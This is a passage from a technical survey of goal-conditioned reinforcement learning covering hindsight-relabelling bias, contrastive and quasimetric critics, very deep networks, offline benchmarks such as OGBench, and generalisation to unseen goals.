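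This problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments, because an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, so selecting episodes by their outcomes can't change what the action appears to do. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that relabelling is unbiased in deterministic environments where every target is reachable from every start. Their counterexample for stochastic environments adds a "freeze" action, which moves the agent to a random state and holds it there permanently. Relabelling then records freezing as a successful way to reach whichever state the agent landed in. They prove that the critic will overrate freezing for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learnt to always choose it.

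Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the distortion at each step. Among relabelled records with the goal g, a next state s′ is more common than it should be by the factor

(chance that g becomes the label, given s′) / (chance that g becomes the label, given only s and a)

In the example, the label is certain to be g if the agent lands at g, and has a 10% chance of being g before the outcome is known. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a factor of 10, which raises the success rate from 10% to 100% among the relabelled records.

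In one experiment, a simulated car trained with ordinary relabelling learnt to run a red light. In another, a robot in a grid world learnt to take a short cut through a square that had a 75% chance of disabling it, although a longer, safe route had a higher expected reward.

### Corrections and their costs

Blier and Ollivier avoid the bias by separating two steps that relabelling combines. For each visited state, their method raises the value of the goal that state achieves. It then carries values from one state to the next using goals drawn independently of the episode, so it never selects transitions by their outcomes. The method learnt in the environment with the freeze action, where relabelling failed. But its estimates varied more from sample to sample, and it never learnt to push a box, a task on which ordinary relabelling succeeded.

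Schramm and colleagues keep relabelling and correct it with weights. Their method mixes relabelled goals with goals that it draws without looking at the outcome, and gives each record the weight

W = p / (αp + (1 − α)q)

Here p is the chance that g becomes the label given s and a, q is the same chance once s′ is also known, and α is the share of goals drawn without looking at the outcome. In the example, half of the 200 records have the goal g regardless of their outcome, so α = 0.5, and p = 0.1. Successes have q = 1 and a weight of about 0.18, while failures have q = 0 and a weight of 2. The 110 successes then count as 20 and the 90 failures as 180, so the estimate is 20/200 = 0.10, the correct value.

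An agent doesn't know p and q, so the network has to estimate them too. This takes about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update as ordinary relabelling. Very large or small weights also make training erratic, so Schramm and colleagues limit them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. Performance was best when c was about 0.3. In the example, that limit would lower the estimate only from 0.55 to about 0.42. The loss of accuracy is probably smaller in long tasks, where a single step seldom changes the odds so sharply. The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything that affects the next state.

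The corrected agents waited at the red light and took the safe route through the grid. In a simulated ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, the corrected robot hit its target 75% of the time, compared with 55% under ordinary relabelling. The two methods performed equally well on the deterministic arm tasks. Schramm and colleagues also tested both methods on a physical wheeled robot whose short route was sometimes blocked. With ordinary relabelling, it kept driving into the obstacle and reached 4 of 10 goals, while the corrected version reached 6 of 10, a small difference for so few trials.

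Other proposals are simpler but less complete. According to Schramm and colleagues, ARCHER gives relabelled and original records different weights, which reduces the bias but is not guaranteed to remove it. They believe the derivation of another method, Bias-Corrected HER, is mistaken because it assumes the next state is independent of the goal. Relabelling breaks that assumption by choosing the goal from what happened next.

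### An optimistic version of the stated objective

The bias can change which route an agent takes. In the earlier river example, the agent can jump, with a 50% chance of success, or take the bridge. With γ = 0.9 and a persistent goal, the jump is worth 0.5 and the bridge 0.81. If the commanded goal is always the far bank and the algorithm stores four relabelled copies of each transition, a thousand jumps produce 1,000 original records with 500 successes, and 2,000 relabelled records for the far bank, all of them successes. The estimate for the jump is therefore 2,500/3,000, or 0.83. The agent chooses the jump because the bridge involves no chance and its estimate stays at 0.81.

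The reward function and the command are as the designer intended, but the critic's estimate of what the jump does has changed. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes relabelling as equivalent to altering the environment so that actions are more likely to lead to the goal. Its example is an agent that has to walk around a cliff and chooses a route too close to the edge. Such an agent still has a goal over states, but it overestimates how likely its actions are to reach that goal. An observer who saw only the jump might wrongly conclude that the agent values speed above arrival or likes risk. Giving the agent a new command wouldn't help, because the same bias affects every goal.

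How much this bias matters depends on how much randomness the agent faces, and many standard tests have none. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles risk. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study only deterministic environments to keep this bias out. They examine a different error, which arises when a method speeds up learning by adding up the rewards of several recorded steps, some of which the current policy wouldn't have taken. Even a deterministic environment can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. If the observation doesn't show whether a door is locked, the result of trying to open it looks random to the critic.

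Methods that don't relabel in this way can have a similar weakness. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that policies trained to imitate high-scoring episodes may "count on luck". *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges an optimistic bias in value functions trained on recorded data without using the actions, because these functions can't tell a good choice from a lucky outcome. It leaves the correction to future work. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides five versions of one maze, with zero to four black holes, to vary the amount of chance. Each hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random.

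Unreachable targets are another source of overconfidence. Relabelling uses only goals that the agent achieved, so the relabelled records include no unreachable ones. This matters for agents that generate their own intermediate targets, some of which may not exist. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) adds two relabelling strategies to the usual ones to counter this overconfidence, and trains an evaluator to reject unreachable targets.

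### Learning from the goal the agent missed

Some recent methods try to learn more from each episode. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, keep ordinary relabelling and add two terms that guide the policy. One encourages it to repeat the actions that led to a relabelled goal. The other pulls the policy for the commanded goal towards a mixture of the actions that an older copy of the policy would take to reach each goal visited during the episode. The idea is that places the agent can already reach may be on the way to places it can't.

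Success at pushing rose from about 10% with ordinary relabelling to 60.5% with the new method, and success at pick-and-place rose from at most 15.3% to 35.4%. The second term contributed more than the first. Ordinary relabelling probably fell far short of its near-perfect results of 2017 because the agents had less practice. An epoch of training had 2,000 steps in the experiments of Lei and colleagues and at least 40,000 in those of Andrychowicz and colleagues. The new method seems to learn faster, but it may not end up better after longer training.

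The theory behind the stepping stones assumes that all states that satisfy a goal can reach one another and are about equally good starting points for other goals. The humanoid that fell over on its target breaks this assumption, because lying there is a much worse starting point than standing. Lei and colleagues also added random noise to the arm's actions. Their method performed best under the noise, while the performance of methods based purely on imitation dropped sharply. But their method's critic still trains on relabelled records without any correction, so a freeze action would presumably distort its estimates too.

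Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, address a gap in goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which discards the original command. If an agent is told to reach B but ends up at C, GCSL learns that its actions lead to C but not that they fail to lead to B. The paper's method, GCSL-NF, learns both. It trains the network to predict success for C and, for B, a number that measures how close the final state came to B. A second network supplies this number after learning which states tend to occur within a few steps of each other, so the method needs no reward function.

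In a room with an obstacle, agents that learnt only from relabelled goals got stuck, and agents that learnt only from the original goals improved slowly. Agents that learnt from both did best. In another test, some agents started training with a bias towards moving right. GCSL-NF recovered from this bias, but GCSL and a DQN with hindsight replay never did, because relabelling turned every walk to the right into a success for a target on the right.

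Another test moved the targets during training. For the first 20,000 episodes, all the targets lay in one of four rooms, and then they moved to the diagonally opposite room while training continued. Every method got worse at the switch. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier accuracy, while the DQN with hindsight replay improved again but stayed further from its targets. Even an agent that takes its goal as an input may need new training when its goals move to an unfamiliar region, and what it learned in the old region can slow its learning.

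The comparisons with hindsight replay call for some caution, because it failed to learn a continuous pushing task in these experiments although Andrychowicz and colleagues had used it to solve a very similar one. The settings or the length of training may have put it at a disadvantage. Hindsight replay also stores every transition with its original command as well as with substituted goals, whereas GCSL discards the original command.

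Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule about the route an agent took across a square. Going from the bottom left to the top right, it had to pass through the top left corner, and on the way back it had to pass through the bottom right. Ordinary relabelling can't express such a rule, because m depends on a single state and any route to that state counts as a success. The researchers therefore removed relabelled segments that skipped the required corner, and trained GCSL-NF to predict failure for complete episodes that broke the rule. For the agents with hindsight replay, they subtracted a penalty from every transition of such an episode, including the relabelled copies, since a forbidden short cut would otherwise have counted as a success for its own endpoint. GCSL-NF learnt the rule more reliably, but both methods needed a programmer to supply a check on the whole route.

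## Simulation experiments: contrastive learning and deeper networks

Hindsight relabelling gives an agent successes to learn from, but the agent still needs a reward function, and its critic learns by bootstrapping. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses neither. Its critic learns to distinguish states that came later on the same *trajectory* (the states and actions of one episode) from states on other trajectories. With much deeper networks, this method has produced some of the best results for simulated agents that collect their own experience. It does less well with fixed datasets, where other methods now lead.

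### A critic that learns by classifying

The critic uses the two-stream design of Schaul and colleagues, except that the first network embeds the action together with the state. The score f(s, a, g) is the dot product of the two embeddings, φ(s, a) and ψ(g). For each recorded state and action, the algorithm picks a *positive* example g⁺, a later state on the same trajectory, and a *negative* example g⁻, a state from a random trajectory. To pick the positive, it draws a random delay, and each extra step of delay is less likely by a factor of γ. The loss is

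−log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability. The loss is small when positives have high scores and negatives have low ones.

In practice, the algorithm takes a batch of records and uses each record's later state as a negative for all the others. Suppose three episodes in a house supply one record each. In the first, the agent steps left in the hall and is later in the kitchen. In the second, it steps up on the stairs and is later in the attic. In the third, it steps right in the hall and is later in the garden. A partly trained critic gives these scores:

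| State and action | Kitchen | Attic | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, step left | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Stairs, step up | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Hall, step right | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The matching pairs lie on the diagonal. A matching pair with score x adds log(1 + e^(−x)) to the loss, and any other pair adds log(1 + e^x). The rows add 1.13, 1.13 and 1.75, for a total of 4.02, or 0.45 per entry. A third of the total comes from one mistake, the score of 1 for reaching the attic by stepping right in the hall, so training lowers that score the most.

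### What the score estimates

Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that the positive example is g, and p(g) the probability that the negative example is g. If positives and negatives are equally common, the best classifier satisfies

e^f = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

Suppose g is the later state 6% of the time after one action, 1% of the time after another, and 2% of the time across all records. The best scores are then log 3, or 1.10, for the first action and log 0.5, or −0.69, for the second. The policy network trains to choose actions with high scores. Dividing by p(g) doesn't affect its choice, because p(g) is the same for every action. (With two negatives for each positive, as in the batch above, every optimal score falls by log 2, which doesn't affect the choice either.)

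Because of the random delay, p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of occupying g, which is the score for a persistent goal.

This estimate avoids hindsight relabelling's bias towards lucky outcomes. In the earlier example of a risky action that succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the 900 failures now affect the estimate because they supply nine tenths of the action's positive examples.

The estimate has a different weakness, which is that it averages the recorded behaviour over all the goals the agent was commanded to reach. Suppose an action takes the agent to a crossroads next to g. An agent commanded to reach g would go straight there, but if only a tenth of the recorded episodes had that command, the agent walks away in most of them. The critic therefore underrates the crossroads. Collecting new data with the improved policy and training again should reduce such errors. Eysenbach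 and colleagues prove that each round gives approximate improvement, provided the algorithm discards trajectories that would have been much more or less likely under the goal the agent reached than under the one it was given. This filter could hurt performance in their experiments, so they mostly used an algorithm without it, which the proof doesn't cover.

Many later versions replace the dot product with a distance. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

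f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

The minus sign is needed so that a smaller distance gives a higher score. A common loss for this version, InfoNCE, is −log of the matching pair's share of the total e^f in its row. If the matching goal is at distance 1 and the other two are at distances 3 and 4, the share is e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + e^(−3) + e^(−4)), or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. Without the minus sign, the share would be 0.04 and the loss 3.35, so training would push the matching embeddings apart. The formula printed in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) omits the minus sign but needs it to fit the usual reading, in which the policy picks the action whose embedding is closest to the goal's.

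### An objective without a hand-written reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues had to write a success test with a tolerance before they could relabel. Contrastive training has no such test. Eysenbach and colleagues define a reward, (1 − γ) times the probability of being at g on the next step, but they use it only to prove what the critic estimates, and the algorithm never computes it.

This strengthens the case that these agents have goals over states, at least as far as the training objective is concerned. A hand-written reward can include a bonus for approaching the box or a penalty on the arm's path, which can only be discovered by reading the code. The contrastive objective can't include such terms, and depends only on how soon and how reliably the agent occupies the commanded state. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to apply the method to arbitrary reinforcement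 learning problems. A designer who wants to protect the glass on the table, for example, can't simply add a penalty for breaking it.

Designers still shape the goal by setting γ and the range of commands, and by deciding which parts of the state a goal includes. For a four-legged robot in a maze, for example, Eysenbach and colleagues used only its position. The critic estimates which states tend to follow each action, but its estimates don't rank states as better or worse. The commanded goal matters only when the policy is trained to pick actions that score highly for it. An agent can therefore fail because its critic's estimates about the maze are wrong, even if nothing is wrong with its goal.

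In the original experiments, contrastive learning was the only method to solve the hardest task with state observations, in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another. It also beat the other methods at pushing. But it needs a lot of experience. Tangri and colleagues found that after a million steps it still couldn't reasonably solve a pushing or pick-and-place task. They improved it by building in a symmetry, so that rotating the whole scene leaves the critic's score unchanged.

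### Up to 1,024 layers

A neural network processes its input in successive layers, and networks for reinforcement learning typically have two to five. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained contrastive agents with many more. To keep training stable, they added the input of each four-layer block to its output, so that the block only has to learn a correction. They also rescaled the values inside each layer and used a smooth activation function. The agents practised ten simulated tasks, starting without demonstrations. Each agent's score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its target.

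| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm, pushing (hard) | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Arm, bin picking | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Four-legged robot, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Four-legged robot, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Four-legged robot, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
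| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The paper sums up the gains as 2 to 5 times in manipulation, over 20 times in long mazes and over 50 times for humanoids. The largest ratios reflect the shallow networks' poor performance more than the deep networks' good performance. In the big maze, the humanoid's score rose a thousandfold, but it still spent only 59 of 1,000 steps near its target. The result without a maze is more impressive, because the humanoid stayed near its target for about two thirds of the episode. Its objective counts time at the target. The 32-layer humanoid that Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues trained only to arrive spent almost no time at its target.

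Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the big maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. The humanoid's behaviour also changed, from falling or throwing itself towards the target with 4 layers to walking upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, a wall stands between the humanoid and its target. Agents with 64 layers often collapsed while trying to get around it, but agents with 256 layers learnt to vault over it, or to sit on it and worm their way across. The objective doesn't distinguish between going over a wall and going round it, so one would expect such a route from an agent with a goal over states.

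Scores in the U-shaped maze continued to improve up to 1,024 layers. Only the critic's two networks were that deep. The researchers kept the policy network at 512 layers because its training broke down at 1,024. Training at the greatest depth took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary off-policy method, learnt faster and the contrastive agents only caught up. Adding layers to SAC, with or without hindsight relabelling, either did not help or made it worse. Depth therefore seems to help only with a suitable training objective, and Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that learning by classification makes the difference.

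Deeper agents might do better because they explore more widely and collect better data, or because they learn more from the same data. One experiment separated these explanations by having a single agent collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network both learnt from it. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so depth helps even when the data is the same. With a shallow collector, both learners did poorly, so the deep network also depends on the wider experience it normally collects itself.

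### What the critic learns about a maze

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues also mapped the critic's scores in the U4 maze, where the robot must first move away from its target. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places near the start, which are close to the target in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. The 64-layer critic gave its highest scores at the target, tapering off along the inner edge of the corridor that leads there.

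Both critics had the same objective and the same target. A robot that follows the shallow critic will head for the wall, and an observer might conclude that it wants to reduce its straight-line distance to the target. No test could tell the two critics apart in an open room, where the straight line is also the shortest route. The maps show that the shallow agent fails at least partly because it has a poor model of how places in the maze connect. But they cover only one maze, so they don't show how often deep critics get the layout right elsewhere.

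### Building in the triangle inequality

If some trajectories go from A to B and others from B to C, but none goes from A to C, a contrastive critic is never trained with C as a positive example for A. It can give the pair a high score only if the network happens to generalise that way.

Shortest routes between states obey the *triangle inequality*. If the shortest route from A to B takes 3 steps and the shortest from B to C takes 4, the shortest from A to C takes at most 7. A function that obeys this rule and gives a distance of 0 from each state to itself is a *quasimetric*. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction, as when an agent can jump off a ledge but has to take the stairs back up. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the optimal cost of reaching one state from another is always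 a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some environment. Training for every goal may be harder than training for one, but the optimal costs then have a known structure, whereas the optimal values for a single fixed goal can form any pattern.

The inequality holds for agents that stop on arrival. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that it also holds for agents that do best by staying at the goal, if a goal specifies both a state and an action.

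Quasimetric methods use networks whose output obeys the inequality whatever their weights are, so it holds even before training, as *NFTR* (2026) points out. Wang, Torralba and colleagues then train the network d(s, g) with two rules:

1. For each recorded step from s to s′, d(s, s′) must not exceed the cost of that step.
2. Subject to that limit, d(s, g) should be as large as possible for random pairs of states.

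They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is that chain's length. In the example, the recorded steps cap d(A, C) at 7, and the second rule pushes it up to 7 if there is no shorter route. The links can come from different trajectories, so this method performs *stitching*, joining pieces of separate trajectories into a route that no single one covers.

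The researchers tested this on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, using records of random driving. Of the methods they compared, only theirs accurately recovered the true distances. The contrastive critic roughly estimated how well the random driver would do, which is a different quantity and generally not a quasimetric.

The method assumes that an action always has the same result. If a jump across the river succeeds half the time, the records contain some successful crossings, and the first rule treats each one as a link that the agent can always use. Quasimetric critics can therefore overvalue lucky outcomes as much as hindsight relabelling does. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) combines a quasimetric network with contrastive and bootstrapped learning to remove this restriction, and reports better results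 than earlier methods, especially on long tasks that involve chance or camera images.

### Learning from fixed datasets

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't discover its mistakes by acting. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a now-standard benchmark for this setting, with 85 datasets from eight types of simulated environment. Each goal is a complete state, although the success test may check only part of it. Each task is tested on five fixed pairs of start and goal. Some datasets contain long journeys through a maze, while others contain only pieces up to four cells long, and the agent may have to join as many as eight of them.

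The success rates below are percentages from the original tests. HIQL, the hierarchical method, first picks an intermediate target and then chooses actions to reach it.

| Task | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long journeys | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Same maze, short pieces | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Moving point, giant maze, short pieces | 0 | 50 | 0 |
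| Moving point, large maze, long journeys | 39 | 86 | 58 |
| Same size of maze, with random teleporters | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 47 | 0 | 6 |
| Arm, arranging four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contrastive method did badly when it had to join short trajectories, as its objective would suggest. The quasimetric method could join them when the agent was a simple point, but its success rate was only 18% with a four-legged robot, which also has to learn to walk. The teleporters, whose random exits include a dead end, cut the quasimetric method's success rate from 86% to 4%, while the contrastive method's fell much less.

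When Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues increased the contrastive method's networks from 4 to 64 layers on three OGBench tasks, performance fell sharply on two and rose slightly on the third. The drops probably didn't happen only because a deep network couldn't collect the wider experience it needs, since their test with a separate collector showed that a deep network can benefit from data it didn't collect.

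Newer methods have raised the scores considerably. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) split each recorded journey in half repeatedly, down to single steps. The critic learns the values of the shortest pieces first and multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A journey of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of doubling, whereas passing values back one step at a time takes about a thousand sequential updates, each of which can add an error. A second training term joins pieces from different journeys. Training on long pieces before short ones cut success in a giant humanoid maze from 93% to 18%.

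Jeon and Lee compared methods on five of the hardest OGBench tasks, with far larger datasets than in the original tests:

| Task | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Best hierarchical | Jeon and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 62 | 3 | 42 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4×5 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 4×6 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Arm, four cubes | 22 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Arm, eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
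| Average | 17 | 1 | 55 | 64 |

More data clearly helps the contrastive method in the humanoid maze, where its average score was 62%, up from 3% in 2024. But the standard deviation was 42 points, so some training runs succeeded and others largely failed. The quasimetric method's architecture guarantees that its distances have the right form, but its average of 1% shows that this isn't enough for it to learn the correct distances. Jeon and Lee's method also uses the rule for how distances combine along a route, but applies it through the training procedure instead of building it into the network's architecture.

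Learning from fixed datasets now works well in simulation for long maze routes and button puzzles, as long as actions have fixed results, which Jeon and Lee's method also assumes. Handling many objects remains difficult. The cube tasks need fewer steps than the giant maze, so length can't be the only problem, and Jeon and Lee leave open why methods that choose intermediate targets do better on the cube tasks. On CALVIN, another simulated manipulation benchmark, their agent completed four subtasks in a row in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best hierarchical method.

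## Held-out tests: targets the agent was never trained on

Anyone who redirects a trained agent will eventually give it a target it never saw in training. Researchers call this an *unseen goal*, but they use the term for at least five different situations, and an agent that succeeds in one may fail in another.

### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose a maze has a crossroads with four corridors, each five cells long, leading north, south, east and west.

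| What is new | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A target among familiar ones | Every second cell serves as a target | One of the cells in between |
| A target in a new region | All targets are in the west, south and east corridors | A cell in the north corridor |
| A pairing of familiar start and target | Trips from the west end to the east end, and from the south end to the north end | A trip from the west end to the north end |
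| A longer route | Trips of up to three cells, all over the maze | A ten-cell trip from the west end to the north end |
| A new environment | Trips in this maze | The same trips after someone has moved a wall |

The kinds overlap. For example, a longer route usually has a start and a target that were never paired in training. The 2015 experiments with universal value functions covered the first three kinds. Agents did far better on held-out cells scattered among the training targets than on a whole held-out room.

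None of the tests below covers the fifth kind. In the maze tests, the simulated robot's input describes its body and position but not the walls, so an agent that has learnt one maze can't tell it is in a different one until it hits a wall.

Whether a target is new also depends on where the agent's data came from. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) found that a popular collection of recorded maze trips, meant to test new pairings, already contained most of the test pairs. Novelty is even harder to control when agents collect their own experience. Researchers can restrict which targets they command, but the agent may wander elsewhere, and both hindsight relabelling and contrastive learning then use the places it visits as targets. A target described as "unseen" in such experiments may only be one that the agent was never commanded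 to reach during training.

Ordinary benchmark scores seldom isolate any of the five kinds. Park and colleagues evaluated their learnt goal embeddings on 20 OGBench tasks, 13 with state inputs and seven with camera images. The datasets come from robots that moved to random places or took random actions, and no targets were deliberately left out. With one standard method, the embeddings raised the score from 35 to 60 out of 100 for moving two cubes and from 26 to 40 for a large maze seen through a camera. The score for dribbling a ball fell from 47 to 31.

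Park and colleagues also ran one test with unfamiliar goals, which they made by adding random noise to the goals in three environments. Agents with the learnt embeddings handled the noise better than agents that received the goals directly. But the noise changed only the description of the target, so this test measures how well agents tolerate a poor description more than how well they reach new targets.

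### Targets in a new region

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of agents that learn from fixed datasets. They built 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand, and in 17 of them the start or the target lay outside the area the data covered. In one group of tasks, the recorded pushes all began and ended on the right side of the table.

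The table gives success rates in percent. Plain imitation relabels the data and copies every action. Weighted imitation gives more weight to actions that a value function rates as better than usual, and drops the worst. The pessimistic method lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Yang and colleagues' method, GOAT, is weighted imitation with extra weight on state-goal pairs on which several value networks disagree.

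| Task | GOAT | Weighted imitation | Plain imitation | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, right to right (familiar) | 96 | 93 | 82 | 83 |
| Push, right to left | 76 | 63 | 40 | 46 |
| Push, left to right | 79 | 68 | 39 | 40 |
| Push, left to left | 76 | 48 | 35 | 35 |
| Average of 9 familiar tasks | 91 | 88 | 62 | 69 |
| Average of 17 unfamiliar tasks | 71 | 62 | 29 | 47 |

An unfamiliar starting side lowered success about as much as an unfamiliar target side, although only an unfamiliar target is an unseen goal in the ordinary sense. The size of the drop also depended on the task. GOAT moved the gripper to the unfamiliar side of the workspace almost every time, but its success at sliding a puck fell from 77% for near targets to 25% for far ones. The rule for moving the gripper is much the same everywhere, whereas a longer slide requires a harder hit than any in the data.

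A simpler experiment shows how the training method can limit where an agent goes. A point moves on a plane, and the best policy is to step straight towards the target. The recorded trips lay mostly in the upper half of a circle, and Yang and colleagues then tested the agents on targets all the way round it. With clean expert data, an agent that copied the recorded actions generalised well, while the pessimistic agent's paths stayed in the upper half. With noisy data, copying failed but weighted imitation still worked. Pessimism keeps an agent from overrating actions it knows little about, but reaching the lower targets required such actions.

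Tangri and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that collect their own experience. The agents learned pushing and pick-and-place with targets from one quadrant of the workspace, then were tested on targets from all four, so a quarter of the test targets were in the quadrant used for training. Both the ordinary contrastive method and the version with a rotation-symmetric critic did worse than when the training targets covered the whole workspace. The symmetric version still did better than the ordinary one, and its results varied less between training runs.

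The symmetric version still lost some performance outside the trained quadrant, even though a quarter turn maps that quadrant onto the next one. Tangri and colleagues describe the symmetry of tabletop tasks as approximate, and an agent that relies on it can generalise only as far as the symmetry holds.

### Turning a new region into a new pairing

Designers don't always know a rule such as rotational symmetry in advance. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy to learn such a rule from demonstrations. Given a new situation, the policy looks up a recorded one, called the *anchor*, and describes the new situation as the anchor plus a difference.

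Suppose the demonstrations place a mug between 0 and 20 cm along a shelf, and the policy is told to place it at 28 cm. The policy can use the demonstration for 18 cm as its anchor and add a difference of 10 cm. The training data includes this anchor and this difference, since the demonstrations for 5 and 15 cm are also 10 cm apart, but not the two combined. The policy combines them through a sum of products, much as a two-stream value function combines a state and a goal. Here the correct position is 18 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 28, and the same formula works for any anchor and difference.

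Jung and colleagues prove that the error for unseen targets is at most a constant times the training error if the true relation has this product form and the differences at test time resemble those in training. The constant depends on the task, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error in practice.

In seven simulated settings covering five manipulation tasks, the policy succeeded on 79% of attempts with unseen targets and 97% with familiar ones. With unseen targets, a standard policy of the same general type succeeded on 30% of attempts, and an older method that also uses anchors succeeded on 58%. On a physical robot that had to place a mug and insert a pipette, the policy succeeded on 50% of attempts, compared with 18% for the standard policy and 39% for the older method.

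In one comparison, a learnt choice of anchor gave 81%, while a random choice gave 66%. A more powerful network raised the new policy's success on unseen targets from 59% to 69% but lowered the standard policy's from 30% to 20%. Success on familiar targets was at least 94% throughout, so it is a poor guide to performance on unseen ones, at least for the standard policy.

A more useful warning sign is a difference from the anchor that only weakly resembles the differences in training. In those cases, the policy's predicted actions were further from the expert's. An operator could check for this before letting the robot move.

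This policy learns by imitating a demonstrator's actions, without a reward or value function, so it isn't trained on a goal over states. The results show that the right structure can let a policy generalize well beyond its training targets, but not that reinforcement learning would produce such a policy.

### From A to B, and from B to C

A new pairing of start and target is hard even though the agent encountered both in training, because many training methods learn only from starts and targets that occurred on the same trajectory.

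Suppose a dataset contains three one-step walks. In the first, the agent goes right from A to B. In the second, it goes left from A to D. In the third, it goes right from B to C. The command is to reach C from A. The agent should go right twice, but no walk contains both A and C.

Value bootstrapping can find this route. Suppose the reward for entering C is 1 and γ is 0.9. From the third walk, the algorithm learns that going right from B has a value of 1. When it updates the first walk, it multiplies the best value at B by γ, so going right from A gets 0.9. Going left gets 0, because no recorded step leads on from D. This works only if the algorithm updates the first walk with C as the goal. Hindsight relabelling that uses only later states of the same walk would never pick C for the first walk, so some goals have to come from other walks.

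In a contrastive critic's training, C appears only as a negative example for A, so a critic that kept a separate score for every pair would give both actions very low scores for reaching C. A neural network may still rank the actions correctly, because its embeddings share one space. Training pulls the embedding of "right from A" towards that of B. If the network also places B and C close together, going right will score higher for C than going left.

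Supervised imitation of relabelled data has the least information to use. At A, its data only show going right to reach B and left to reach D, so its choice for C depends on which of those two targets C resembles more. If C's coordinates are more like D's, the agent goes left.

Ghugare and colleagues call this ability to recombine familiar starts and targets *combinatorial generalisation*. They prove that collecting more data does not necessarily add the missing pairs. If one person always walks from A to B or D and another always walks from B to C, even an infinite number of their walks contains no trip from A to C. The researchers recorded new maze datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, then told agents to travel between regions. Two imitation methods did poorly. Ten times as much data barely helped one of them, and adding layers to its network didn't help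 at all.

To fix this, they create the missing records. The algorithm takes a record such as "at A, go right to reach B", finds a state near B on another walk, and picks a later state from that walk, such as C. It then adds the record "at A, go right to reach C". This improved one of the imitation methods on five of six tasks with state inputs. The method needs a way to tell which states are near each other, and straight-line distance can be misleading. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but a record that joins them would be false.

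### Does stitching need bootstrapping?

The three-walk example favours bootstrapping because the first walk ends exactly where the third begins, which rarely happens outside small grids. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compare an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path rarely does. They distinguish *exact stitching*, in which the two recorded routes share a waypoint, from *generalised stitching*, in which they don't and the network has to generalise to connect them.

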